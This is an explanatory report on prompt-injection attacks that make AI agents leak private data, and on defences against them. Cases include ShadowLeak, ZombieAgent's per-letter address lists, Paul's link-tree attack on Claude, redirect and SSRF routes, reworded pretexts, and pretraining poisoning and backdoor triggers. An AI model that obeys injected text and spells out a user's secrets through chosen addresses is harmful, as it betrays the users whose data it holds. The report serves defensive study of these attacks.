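A rule protects only the tools that use it. The Rovo tool that remained available despite the web-search setting had no such rule, and PromptArmor found that it could open an address the agent had just built. Either exact-address rule would have blocked that request. Fixing that tool alone would still have left a gap, because Rovo also displayed remote images from its answers.

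Claude had a similar mismatch. The exact-address rule governed `web_fetch`, but Cowork's upload went out through a command in the sandbox, where a domain list applied. OpenAI's macOS and iPhone apps both lacked the first image check. Rehberger expects the same problem with the newer rule, because some developers at a large company may not know it exists.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the company's Safe Url mechanism now covers navigation and bookmarks in the Atlas browser, and searches and navigation in Deep Research. Searches are included because a query can carry private data as easily as a web address can. Small applications that ChatGPT builds run in a sandbox that detects unexpected communication and asks for the user's consent.

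### From ShadowLeak to the public index

OpenAI adopted its current rule after researchers had defeated earlier ones. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* describes another bypass of the 2023 image check, which Rehberger reported in October 2024.

On 18 June 2025, the security vendor Radware reported ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. Hidden instructions gave the agent a link to the attacker's site and told it to append private data to the address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, not the user's browser. OpenAI told Radware on 3 September that it had fixed the flaw. After the fix, ChatGPT would open an address only as it had received it, without adding anything, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*.

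Twenty-three days later, Radware reported a way around the fix. In *ZombieAgent*, the attacker sends the user an email that lists a ready-made web address for each letter and digit, and one for a space. When the user next asks ChatGPT to do something with Gmail, ChatGPT reads the email, finds the information the attacker wants, and spells it out by opening the matching addresses one at a time. ChatGPT never alters an address, so the attack doesn't break the new rule.

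Requests can arrive in the wrong order, which would scramble the message. Radware dealt with this by numbering the addresses, so that one stands for "a" in the first position and another for "a" in the second. Covering every letter and digit in ten positions takes 360 addresses. Radware claims a 100% success rate for an improved version of the attack but does not say how many times it tried the attack.

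OpenAI fixed ZombieAgent on 16 December 2025. According to the news article *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, ChatGPT would no longer open a link from an email unless the link was in a well-known public index or the user had supplied it. This restriction is close to the general rule OpenAI published the following month. The addresses on Radware's list were on a newly made site, so they would now fail this check.

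An attacker can still wait for the crawler to visit, or use pages it has already seen. Rehberger points out that any fair-sized blog probably has 36 indexed pages. The pages don't need names like "a" and "b", because the attacker can specify in the injected text which page stands for which letter. He adds that OpenAI acknowledges this limit in its technical paper.

### Links inside fetched pages

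Anthropic's rule failed in a similar way in July 2026. Willison (2026) describes how the researcher Ayush Paul exploited Claude's permission to follow links in pages it had already fetched. Paul built a website that told visiting AI assistants to identify their user by browsing to the user's profile letter by letter. Each page had a link for every letter, and each link led to another page of links. The site showed this version only to requests that named Claude as the visitor.

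Claude had notes about Paul from earlier conversations, and the links it chose revealed his name, home city and employer. *The Read-Only Lie*, a personal blog post by dyb, adds that Claude had never been told the city and inferred it from the name of a school hackathon. Deleting sensitive facts from an assistant's memory may therefore not be enough if the model can infer them from what remains.

Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it paid no bounty. It fixed it by stopping `web_fetch` from opening links that appear only in pages it has fetched. This also limits ordinary browsing, because Claude can no longer go from a manual's table of contents to a chapter unless a search result or the user supplies the chapter's address.

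OpenAI's index would probably have stopped this attack too. Each of Paul's pages had 27 links, one for each letter and one for a hyphen, so covering every ten-character name would require 27¹⁰ final pages, about 206 trillion. No crawler could record them all in advance, even though a website can generate each one on request. An attack that uses a fixed alphabet of 36 pages needs far less preparation.

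Hostile addresses can also enter the conversation without a page fetch. When Anthropic released the tool in September 2025, Willison pointed out that developers often paste untrusted text, such as an email, into a message the software labels as the user's. Every link in that text then counts as user-supplied.

Tool results have the same weakness, and they may also let Claude make an address fetchable by writing it itself. Suppose an app gives Claude a tool that saves a note and returns the saved text. Claude could save a note containing an address with a password in it, then fetch that address because it now appears in a tool result. A later edition of Anthropic's documentation describes a setting, `url_sources`, that lets developers exclude addresses found only in the results of their own tools. Developers who handle other people's text should use this setting to exclude those addresses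 and keep that text out of user messages.

### How much a choice of addresses can carry

ZombieAgent and Paul's attack send data through a choice among permitted addresses, so the limit that applied to CamoLeak's images applies here too: with *n* addresses, each request carries at most log₂ *n* bits, or about 5.2 bits for 36 addresses. A secret of *S* bits therefore takes at least

*k* = ⌈ *S* ÷ log₂ *n* ⌉

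requests, where the brackets mean rounding up. A 16-character code made of lower-case letters and digits contains 16 × log₂ 36, or about 82.7 bits. A six-digit login code contains log₂ 1,000,000, or about 19.9 bits.

| Permitted addresses | Bits per request | Requests for a six-digit code | Requests for a 16-character code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 (Paul's links on each page) | 4.75 | 5 | 18 |
| 36 (one per letter and digit) | 5.17 | 4 | 16 |
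| 360 | 8.49 | 3 | 10 |
| 4,096 | 12 | 2 | 7 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.93 | 1 | 5 |

By dyb's estimate, Paul's attack took about 30 requests and carried some 143 bits. That is far less data than a typical file upload, but a name, a password or a login code can be that small.

The number of addresses an attacker can use depends on the rule. Under OpenAI's rule as published, the addresses need only be in the index. An attacker who published 10,000 pages, one for each four-digit PIN, and got the crawler to record them all could learn a PIN from one request. Under Anthropic's rule, the addresses must appear in the conversation, so they take up context. A list of 4,096 addresses of 40 characters each would take about 41,000 tokens, at the ratio of roughly four characters per token implied by Anthropic's figures for web pages. That fits in a current model's context but would be unusual in an email. Developers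 can reduce the number of addresses that fit by capping the length of fetched pages.

Limiting the number of requests reduces the leak in proportion. Anthropic's tool has a `max_uses` parameter for this but sets no default limit. With 36 addresses, a limit of five still leaks almost 26 bits, which is enough for the six-digit code. According to the later documentation, the limit also applies per turn, so an attack spread over several turns gets a new allowance each time. A strict limit would hinder research agents, which may have good reason to open 50 pages. A limit on pages per site would interfere less, because legitimate research usually covers many sites, though an attacker could respond by using several domains.

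Rehberger makes two related proposals. The vendor could cache each response for a few minutes, or it could forbid the agent from visiting the same full address twice in a session. Either would prevent the attacker from receiving a repeated letter by reusing that letter's address. If the agent loads each of 36 addresses exactly once, only their order carries information, and the maximum is

log₂(36!) ≈ 138 bits.

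Letting the agent stop early adds less than two bits to the cap, which is well above the 82.7 bits in the 16-character code. When the agent loads *r* different addresses out of 36, their order can carry log₂(36! ÷ (36 − *r*)!) bits, which passes 82.7 at *r* = 18. In theory, the attacker needs only two extra requests to send the code despite the ban on repeats.

A model would struggle to reach that limit, because it would have to convert the secret into a sequence without repeats, which is harder than spelling it out. If the model can run code, it could use a program to do the conversion. Numbered addresses avoid the difficulty. With one address for each of 36 characters in each of 16 positions, or 576 in total, the agent can send the 16-character code in 16 requests without repeating an address, and the requests can arrive in any order. Radware had used this method before Rehberger made his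 proposals. Paul's site did not repeat addresses either, since each one was a letter longer than the last. Rehberger claims only that his measures would make attacks harder, which is about right.

A cache could give more protection if it held the page before the agent asked for it. OpenAI's crawler has visited every address in its index, so in principle the agent could read a stored copy. No request would then reach the attacker's server, and the attacker would learn nothing from the agent's choice of page. The drawback is that stored copies can be out of date, which would matter for hotel prices but hardly at all for a ten-year-old article. Anthropic caches pages to save time, but a site still receives the first request for each address, and newer versions of Anthropic's fetch tool let developers bypass the cache.

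The vendor can also look for request patterns that suggest an attack. dyb suggests watching for a series of requests that come quickly, go to one domain, and each have a path one character longer than the last. Longer paths alone would raise false alarms on manuals and blogs with numbered pages, so dyb would require all three signs. Nobody appears to have tested this detector. It is designed for Paul's site and would miss numbered addresses, whose paths do not grow.

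dyb's stronger proposal is a gateway that removes any part of an address the agent has chosen. That would close the leak through paths but make it impossible to browse a site with several pages. As a compromise, the agent could follow links only on domains the user has named in that conversation. Even then some information could escape, because the time of a request or the mere fact that it happened can answer a yes-or-no question.

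### Redirects and internal network addresses

OpenAI's main technical objection to domain lists is that a trusted domain can redirect a request elsewhere, so checking only the first domain misses where the request ends up. If an address on a trusted domain contains both the attacker's site as the redirect destination and the user's password, the redirect can pass the password to the attacker. Oasis Security's *Claude.ai Prompt Injection to Data Exfiltration* describes an open redirect on `claude.com`, which the researchers combined with the file-upload route from the Cowork case. An exact-address rule is less vulnerable to this attack, because an address containing the user's password should fail the check before the agent makes any request.

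Claude Code doesn't automatically follow a redirect to another host. According to unofficial documentation on Mintlify, its fetching tool reports the new address to the model, which must then make a separate request. This gives the software another chance to check the destination. If the software accepts any address that a tool has supplied, it must make an exception for addresses from these redirect reports. Otherwise, a site could get an address approved by redirecting to it.

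A redirect can also send an agent to an internal address. A vendor's server or a user's laptop can often reach pages that outsiders cannot, such as an internal wiki or a router's settings page. Cloud companies usually run a metadata service at the address 169.254.169.254, where a server can get temporary credentials for itself. If an attacker gets an agent to open one of these addresses, which security engineers call server-side request forgery, the response enters the model's context and a later request may leak it.

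None of the three rules fully prevents an agent from fetching internal addresses. A rule that accepts any address already in the conversation may accept an internal one from an email. A public crawler shouldn't have recorded an internal page, but a page in its index may have begun redirecting to one since the crawler's visit. An approved domain can also lead to an internal address if somebody changes its DNS records, which translate domain names into network addresses. An attacker who controls those records can supply a public address when the software checks the domain and a private one when it connects a moment later.

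The fetching program can close these gaps by treating every redirect as a new request:

1. Accept only `http` and `https`, and interpret the address with the same code that will make the request.
2. Apply the address rule.
3. Look up the network address, and refuse it if it belongs to a private network, the machine itself or the metadata service.
4. Connect to that network address without looking it up again.
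5. If the server sends a redirect, return to step 1, and give up after a few redirects.

These checks depend on correct code, so a firewall should also stop the fetching program from reaching the internal network. If an agent needs the company wiki, a separate tool that can read only the wiki is safer than letting the tool that opens strangers' links reach it too.

### When to ask the user

Telling the agent to find another source doesn't interrupt the user, but the agent may then base its answer on a worse page. Asking the user whether to fetch the original page keeps that page available, but it protects her only if she can judge whether the fetch is safe.

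OpenAI's warning in January 2026 displayed the unverified address and let the user copy or open it. In March, OpenAI described showing the user the information that the request would transmit. This information is easier to judge than a long address, especially if the address encodes the data. Showing it doesn't help much against ZombieAgent, because an address that stands for the letter "a" contains nothing private, and the user would have to notice the whole sequence of addresses.

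Attackers can also abuse the confirmation prompt itself. The Hacker News mentions Lies-in-the-Loop, an attack on Claude Code and Microsoft's Copilot Chat in VS Code that exploits users' trust in these prompts to run malicious code. The software should therefore build its warning from the actual request and leave out any explanation written by the model, because the model may be repeating the attacker's words.

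OpenAI argues against strict domain lists partly because frequent warnings can train people to click through without thinking. Rentier Digital says that nobody reads the prompts. Neither offers measurements, so the size of the effect on users of AI agents is unclear. The concern is still reasonable, because a strict rule could produce many harmless warnings. Suppose an agent opens 40 pages for each report and a tenth of them are not in the index. Someone who orders five reports a week would have to answer 20 warnings a week, or about 1,000 a year, and might never meet a real attack.

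A vendor can have the agent ask about an address only when the user knows something the software doesn't. For example, a user can recognise the address of an unlisted document she wrote herself. If the agent needs an article about hotels and many would do, it should choose another one and mention in its answer that it skipped a page. Approving a site once at the start of a task would spare the user a question about each page, provided strangers cannot publish on that site. During a scheduled task, no user is available to answer, so the agent should refuse unverified addresses and list them for later.

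Some users may prefer to restrict an agent's requests in advance. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode limits outgoing requests that could transfer sensitive data, and Willison reports that OpenAI has begun offering it on personal accounts, including free ones. Users lose some browsing ability, which is reasonable when they are discussing medical records but irritating when they are planning a holiday.

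## Limiting what injected instructions can do

Address rules and image policies block certain routes for data to leave, but they don't stop an injected instruction from making an agent delete a file, book the wrong room or give the user a false summary. Developers can try to make the model recognise and ignore injected text, or design the system so that a model that obeys the text does little harm.

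OpenAI and Anthropic both use some of each approach. The first makes attacks less likely to succeed, while the second can rule out certain outcomes, usually by removing one of the agent's capabilities.

### Teaching the model to ignore injected text

A developer can show a model hostile pages during training and reward it for continuing with the user's task. A classifier can flag incoming text that looks like an injected command. The software can also mark outside text using delimiters or a separate input channel.

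The best evidence for this approach comes from system cards, the test reports that developers publish with new models. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 gives results with and without "probes", classifiers that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. The figures below are for models using extended thinking.

| Test | Attempts allowed | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 with probes |
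|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of 28 scenarios | 1 | 0.5% | 0.2% | – |
| Same benchmark | 15 | 5.5% | 2.0% | – |
| Coding, successful attempts | 200 per scenario | 7.03% | 0.56% | 0.18% |
| Coding, scenarios broken at least once | 200 per scenario | 23 of 40 | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use, successful attempts | 200 per scenario | 7.14% | 0.54% | 0.25% |
| Computer use, scenarios broken at least once | 200 per scenario | 7 of 14 | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |

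The first two rows come from a benchmark that Anthropic built with the security firm Gray Swan, two government institutes and other developers. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark replays 1,130 attacks that people had already found, so it doesn't measure how well Opus 5 would resist new attacks written for it. In the other two tests, an automated attacker adapted its attempts, although in the coding test it had practised on earlier models.

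The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser-agent scenarios, which Anthropic chose so that the model always saw the attack. That result is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts were made and whether safeguards were on. In an earlier browser test that allowed 100 attempts per environment, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 8.0% for Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards.

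Attack success rates can rise sharply with repeated attempts. The technology news site VentureBeat reports that a single attack on Opus 4.6 in a computer-use test succeeded 17.8% of the time, but by the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. A low average can also hide a higher success rate in one scenario. Opus 5's 0.54% attack success rate in computer use represents about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all from one scenario in which attacks succeeded about 7.5% of the time.

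Anthropic points out that real attackers rarely get to practise on their target, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. However, if 100,000 agents read an attacker's page, the attacker gets 100,000 attempts. If the benchmark's 0.2% success rate held on ordinary pages, 200 of them would succeed.

Claude Code's auto mode adds a classifier that checks the agent's actions as well as what it reads. Willison reports that Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test it on 72 injection scenarios, and that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models. He wants more independent confirmation, and he doubts that any version of auto mode could stop a software package whose instructions tell the agent to run a second, malicious package before the tests, because running the second package would look like ordinary setup.

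Published defences have a poor record once attackers can adapt. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) summarises a study of 12 defences, most of which were originally reported to have near-zero attack success rates. Adaptive attacks got past most of them more than 90% of the time. OpenAI says classifiers that screen incoming text don't usually catch fully developed injections, because spotting one becomes as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context.

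### The same leak in different words

In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) measured how much an injection's wording matters. They gave an agent a web page to summarise, a made-up secret in its context, and a policy that allowed it to send the secret only to one trusted host. The agent made a single decision, and mock tools recorded what it tried to send. They counted an attack as successful if the agent leaked the secret after reading the hostile page but not after reading a clean one.

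The researchers first tried to extract a secret with ten familiar kinds of injection, such as direct commands, hidden HTML and false urgency. GPT-4o resisted all 200 attempts. They then tried seven rewordings that presented the leak as a routine step. Some described the secret as a value the request needed, such as an integrity check or a configuration setting, and others gave the attacker's host a name resembling the trusted one. Two of the seven worked on GPT-4o every time, three worked in 10% to 70% of trials, and two never worked.

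| Model | Ten familiar attacks | Reworded attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22.0% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.0% | 27.5% |

The last column also includes a plainly worded page, which never worked on the two OpenAI models. Without it, GPT-4o's rate would be 45.7%. Mistral is the exception, since many of the familiar attacks worked on it and rewording hardly changed its rate. A wording that worked on one model could fail on another, as with the configuration setting, which succeeded every time on GPT-4o and never on GPT-4o mini.

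Small changes in phrasing also mattered. Rahman and Kim wrote five paraphrases of the integrity check, which succeeded on GPT-4o between 0% and 100% of the time, with a mean of 52%. They calculate that an attacker who tried three of these paraphrases would succeed about 96% of the time. The integrity check was one of their two best pretexts, and paraphrases of the other, the configuration setting, averaged a 14% success rate.

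Finding a new pretext that worked was harder. Thirteen new pretexts failed in all 130 attempts. When Rahman and Kim kept a page that worked and changed only the name and purpose of the requested field, four neutral names succeeded in 10 of 40 trials. A working page is therefore useful to other attackers, who can copy its structure even if they couldn't have invented it.

These percentages shouldn't be applied to current products, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and four of the other models are small. Rahman and Kim also tried some of the pages on the ChatGPT product, which leaked nothing in 48 trials. They can't tell whether a different model, a filter or the system prompt explains this result, and they checked for the secret only in ChatGPT's reply. The warning about testing does carry over, since a model can resist every familiar attack in a test and still fail when someone rewrites those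 attacks.

### Why wording matters

Ye and colleagues argue that a model might resist instructions injected into a page for either of two reasons. It may perceive the page as data, in which case no wording of the attack should work, or it may recognise a familiar kind of attack, which leaves it exposed to unfamiliar ones. Results from their classifiers, described earlier, suggest that models infer the source of text largely from its style, and they conclude that current models depend on recognising attacks.

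Their experiments with forged reasoning support this. When they rephrased the forgeries to remove the model's characteristic style but kept the argument, success fell from 61% to 10%. Absurd arguments succeeded almost as often as plausible ones (60% compared with 63%). Plain claims about who was speaking also had an effect. They ranked templates by how strongly the model's internal activity resembled its response to user text. Templates that declared a command to be from the user made up all of the top 5%, but only 24% of those tested.

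Rahman and Kim's results fit this explanation. Removing the confidentiality policy raised the success rate of reworded attacks on GPT-4o only from 31.9% to 38.1%, so the policy had little effect. Calling the secret a credential stopped the attack even on a page where it otherwise worked, which suggests the model was reacting to a suspicious word. But Rahman and Kim didn't examine the model's internal activity, so the connection between the two papers is an inference.

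Recognition also has a drawback when it works. Ye and colleagues argue that an agent trained to treat uploads as suspicious must treat the user's own upload requests the same way, which shifts control over what is allowed from the user to the model.

### Which defences stopped the reworded attacks

Rahman and Kim tested defensive instructions in the system prompt on GPT-4o and compared the other defences on a Llama 3.1 8B agent. They used different software for the two sets of tests, so rates are comparable only within each model.

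| Defence | Model | Successful reworded attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary confidentiality policy | GPT-4o | 31.9% |
| Policy listing forbidden uses, "in any form" | GPT-4o | 0% |
| Similar list without "in any form" | GPT-4o | 48.8% |
| None | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% |
| Page in a separate input channel | Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8% |
| SecAlign | Llama 3.1 8B | 32.5% |
| Separate planner and reader | Llama 3.1 8B | 0% |
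| Allow-list of destinations | Llama 3.1 8B | 0% |

The longer policy stopped every attack with almost no tradeoff, but its success depended on one phrase, and few developers would want to rely on that.

SecAlign is a version of Llama that its developers fine-tuned to ignore commands in a channel reserved for untrusted text. When Rahman and Kim tested it with a standard injection, it blocked the attack in all 20 trials, while the original model obeyed every time, so they had set it up correctly. But SecAlign still followed about a third of the reworded attacks. This may be partly because its developers trained it on ordinary text tasks rather than tool use.

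Rahman and Kim decline to rank the three weaker Llama conditions because, they say, identical runs differed by about 13 points. But those runs had 51 and 64 successes out of 160, a difference of 13 trials, or about 8 points. The separate channel did 17.6 points worse than no defence, so it may have made this agent more vulnerable. Repeating the test would settle whether it did.

A dedicated detector did much better. GPT-4o mini, asked only to judge whether a page contained an instruction to disclose or transmit a secret, flagged all 80 injected pages in the test and no clean ones. Its prompt described the behaviour to look for, so Rahman and Kim treat this result as an upper bound.

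They also tried a filter that blocked any outgoing request containing the secret, but asking GPT-4o to encode the secret defeated it. A second version could undo several encodings, but ROT13, a simple letter substitution, got past it every time. No attack got past the allow-list, though as in the eBay experiment, this follows almost directly from how such a list works.

### Separating the planner from the reader

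The planner and reader in this test are a simplified form of CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). In CaMeL, a planning model turns the user's request into a short program without seeing any untrusted text. A reading model extracts information from that text but can't use tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels each value with where it came from and who may receive it.

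Take the user with a connected mailbox and a page comparing conference hotels. Suppose she now asks which of the hotels have rooms on her conference dates, which are in her mail. The planner might write:

```
mail   = search_mail("conference dates")
dates  = read(mail, "first and last night")
page   = fetch("https://hotels.example/compare")
hotels = read(page, "name, price, nights available")
show(hotels with rooms on dates)
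```

| Part | What it sees | What it may return |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Her request, the address she pasted and the list of tools | The program |
| Reader, first use | The messages the search found | Two dates |
| Reader, second use | The page, including its hidden instruction | A name, a price and available nights for each hotel |
| Interpreter | The program, the values and their labels | Permitted tool calls, then the answer |

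The page's hidden instruction reaches only the reader, and only in its second use, when it can't access the mail or make requests. The reader could still follow the instruction by writing a false price or putting an address in a hotel's name. The planner never receives the price or name fields, so the program doesn't change.

A badly written program could still create a leak. For example, the planner might have added a line that takes a booking address from the page, attaches the dates and fetches the result. The dates carry a label that allows only the user to receive them, and the combined address inherits it. The interpreter checks the label before calling `fetch` and, because the hotel site would receive the dates, blocks the call or asks the user. Encoding the dates wouldn't bypass this check, because the label follows the value through every step of the program.

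The labels must also cover choices, since the program could reveal the dates by which of several fixed addresses it opens, as in ZombieAgent.

In Rahman and Kim's test, the planner-reader split caused one of ten summaries of clean pages to miss the main people or things on the page. Ten runs are too few for a precise estimate, and summarizing is an easy case because the plan doesn't depend on what the page contains. Rahman and Kim also report their security results slightly inconsistently, giving both zero leaks in 100 familiar attacks and one planner error in 100.

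CaMeL's own evaluation found substantially larger losses on tasks where the next step depends on the content. If the hotel page lists availability in a separate PDF, for instance, a planner that can't read the page won't know to open the file. The developer could let the reader return a link and have the planner allow for one extra fetch, but each exception gives the page's owner more influence over what the agent does.

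### Meta's Rule of Two

Many developers won't build an interpreter, but they can still take away one of the agent's capabilities. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that, until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data;
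- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, a person should approve the agent's actions, or some other reliable check should take the person's place. The rule resembles Willison's three conditions for data theft, but property C adds the power to change things. Meta gives an example of removing each property:

| Removed | Example | How |
|---|---|---|
| A | A coding agent with access to production systems | Filter its data by who wrote it |
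| B | A research agent that browses the web | Run the browser in a sandbox without the user's logged-in sessions |
| C | A travel assistant that knows the user's details | Confirm every booking, and don't let the agent open addresses it has constructed |

The coding agent's software needs provenance labels to filter by author. An agent may also change configuration during a session. For example, it could browse hotels, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens the user's mail.

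Willison liked the rule but objected to Meta's diagram, which marked the combination of A and C as "safe". An agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter to its user's security. Meta replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

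Ayzenberg's definition answers the objection but leaves the developer with the hard part, which is deciding what counts as a sensitive system. For example, an agent that reads public comments and updates a company's help pages handles no private data, yet a hostile comment could make it add a fraudulent link that thousands of customers see. The rule works here only if the developer counts the public help site as a sensitive system. A developer who checks only for private data would conclude that the agent may run unattended.

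Starting a new session may not protect an agent with persistent memory, because it may read back a note that a hostile page planted the day before. Human approval, Meta's fallback for agents that need all three properties, is also weak. Meta itself cautions that users may confirm warnings blindly. In the Anthropic study that Willison describes, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their permission prompts, and only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic's auto mode would have blocked 89% of those commands. Anthropic has an interest in that comparison, but the testers' low refusal rate is still a reason to worry about depending on human approval.

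### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* describes what users lose when they turn on this optional setting, which restricts outgoing requests. ChatGPT can then browse only cached copies of pages, and search results may be stale or missing. Deep research and agent mode are off, ChatGPT can't download files for analysis, and it may not display images in its answers. Users can still upload files.

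Willison likes that Lockdown Mode's restrictions don't depend on the judgement of an AI system that an attacker could manipulate. He also infers from the setting's existence that ChatGPT's defaults don't robustly protect against a determined attacker. OpenAI doesn't promise that Lockdown Mode protects users completely. An instruction in a cached page or uploaded file can still distort an answer, and data could leave through a connected app.

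On personal and small-business accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and changes made through apps when these conflict with its protections. In workspaces that an organisation manages, it doesn't automatically disable every app, so apps are the main thing for an administrator to check. OpenAI advises administrators not to let an app write anywhere an attacker might see the result. Lockdown Mode doesn't change the network access of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

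Users can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat, which is risky if that chat contains private files. Lockdown Mode doesn't change whether OpenAI may train on a conversation, so text from a hostile page could still end up in training data.

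## Screening web pages before pre-training

The safeguards described so far act while an assistant is running, so they can't change what the model learned in pre-training. Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Most of that text comes from web pages, and strangers can add text to many of them.

### From a public page to a model's weights

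A page usually goes through five steps before it influences a model:

1. A crawler downloads the page. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages.
2. Software extracts the main text and drops pages that are too short, too repetitive, in the wrong language or of low quality.
3. Software removes duplicates.
4. The developer mixes the sources, often giving extra weight to trusted ones such as Wikipedia.
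5. The model predicts each token of the mixture, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make the right token more likely next time.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tracked reader comments through the steps before training. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, replaced real comments in the saved copies with their own text (about 38 words each), and ran the altered copies through the filters used for Dolma 3, an open dataset.

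| Condition | Share that meets it |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% |
| The page passes the language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |

Each share counts only what passed the row above, so the chance that a comment gets from a random crawled page into the dataset is their product:

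0.034 × 0.719 × 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

Removing duplicates made no difference. Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of Dolma 3's documents, so an attacker could in principle reach a larger share through comments, but only by posting on every page that accepts them.

Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker who picks pages at random would have to try between 100,000 and a million of them to get 250 poisoned pages into the dataset. By the same figures, about 4% of attempts would succeed on pages known to have comments, so about 6,300 comments would be enough. The real number is probably higher, because the researchers posted nothing on live sites and so didn't have to get past spam filters and moderators.

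Common Crawl, by contrast, did not capture advertisements, because it saves a page before running the scripts that load them. An ad can therefore be absent from training data built from Common Crawl and still hijack an assistant that reads the fully loaded page, as in the 2023 attack on Bing Chat.

### Why an injected instruction may teach a model nothing

Even if an injected instruction gets into the dataset, it can't trigger any action during pre-training, because there is no user, mailbox or tool. The model only learns to predict the instruction as text. It may become slightly better at predicting that hotel pages contain such sentences, which doesn't help the attacker.

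An attacker's text can change how a later model behaves only if enough copies get through the filters. From those copies, the model must learn a connection the attacker can use, either between a trigger and an action or between a name and a claim. That connection must survive the rest of training, and if it depends on a trigger, the trigger must appear when people use the model.

Some developers also have a model rewrite web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish and instruction-repetition attacks but kept about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's opinions. An attacker trying to poison training data would therefore do better with plausible prose than with commands.

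### Bought domains and timed edits

Poisoning through comments depends on chance, but *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski et al., 2023) described two routes that let an attacker choose which dataset entries to poison.

Split-view poisoning exploits datasets that contain only image addresses and captions. Everyone who uses such a dataset has to download the images again, perhaps years after its maintainer collected them. If a domain in the dataset has expired, an attacker can buy it and serve different images. In the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined, between 0.29% and 6.48% of the images were on expired domains, with the highest shares in the oldest datasets. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each list hundreds of millions of images.

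Carlini and colleagues bought some of these domains, served no images, and counted over 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. They also simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. They checked two of the datasets for signs of such an attack and found none.

The other route, frontrunning, exploits Wikipedia's snapshots, which developers use instead of crawling the live site. The snapshot program copies articles in a fixed order on a published schedule, so an attacker can usually predict to within about 30 minutes when it will reach an article. If the attacker edits the article just before then, the snapshot keeps the change even if an editor soon reverts it. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edits that an attacker could get malicious changes into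 6.5% of English articles. The median for the other languages they examined was 8.2%, and the highest was 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and their estimate doesn't account for bans or limits on how fast one person can edit.

Six of the datasets now come with cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from each image that change if the image does. The most popular download tool can now check them, but three datasets released after the paper first appeared had none. Wikimedia acknowledged the snapshot problem, but the paper reports no change to the procedure. The paper proposes holding each snapshot for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections before release. Based on how quickly past vandalism was reverted, this would catch about 90% of it, compared with 50% after five minutes.

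A developer who stores each page's text when crawling it doesn't have the split-view problem, because the model trains on the stored copy. Comments and hostile pages already online at the time of the crawl remain a problem.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

Researchers used to express the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that larger datasets would be harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionally more clean text, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data.

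Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a fixed trigger and several hundred random tokens. The intended backdoor was to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity, which for a text of *N* tokens is

PPL = exp( −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ )

where *p*ᵢ is the probability a model gave to token *i*. Unpredictable text has a high perplexity. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant a noticeable breakdown, and with 250 documents every model size ended above 200. With 100 documents the attack failed.

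The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data when the team taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German, and when they poisoned the fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model.

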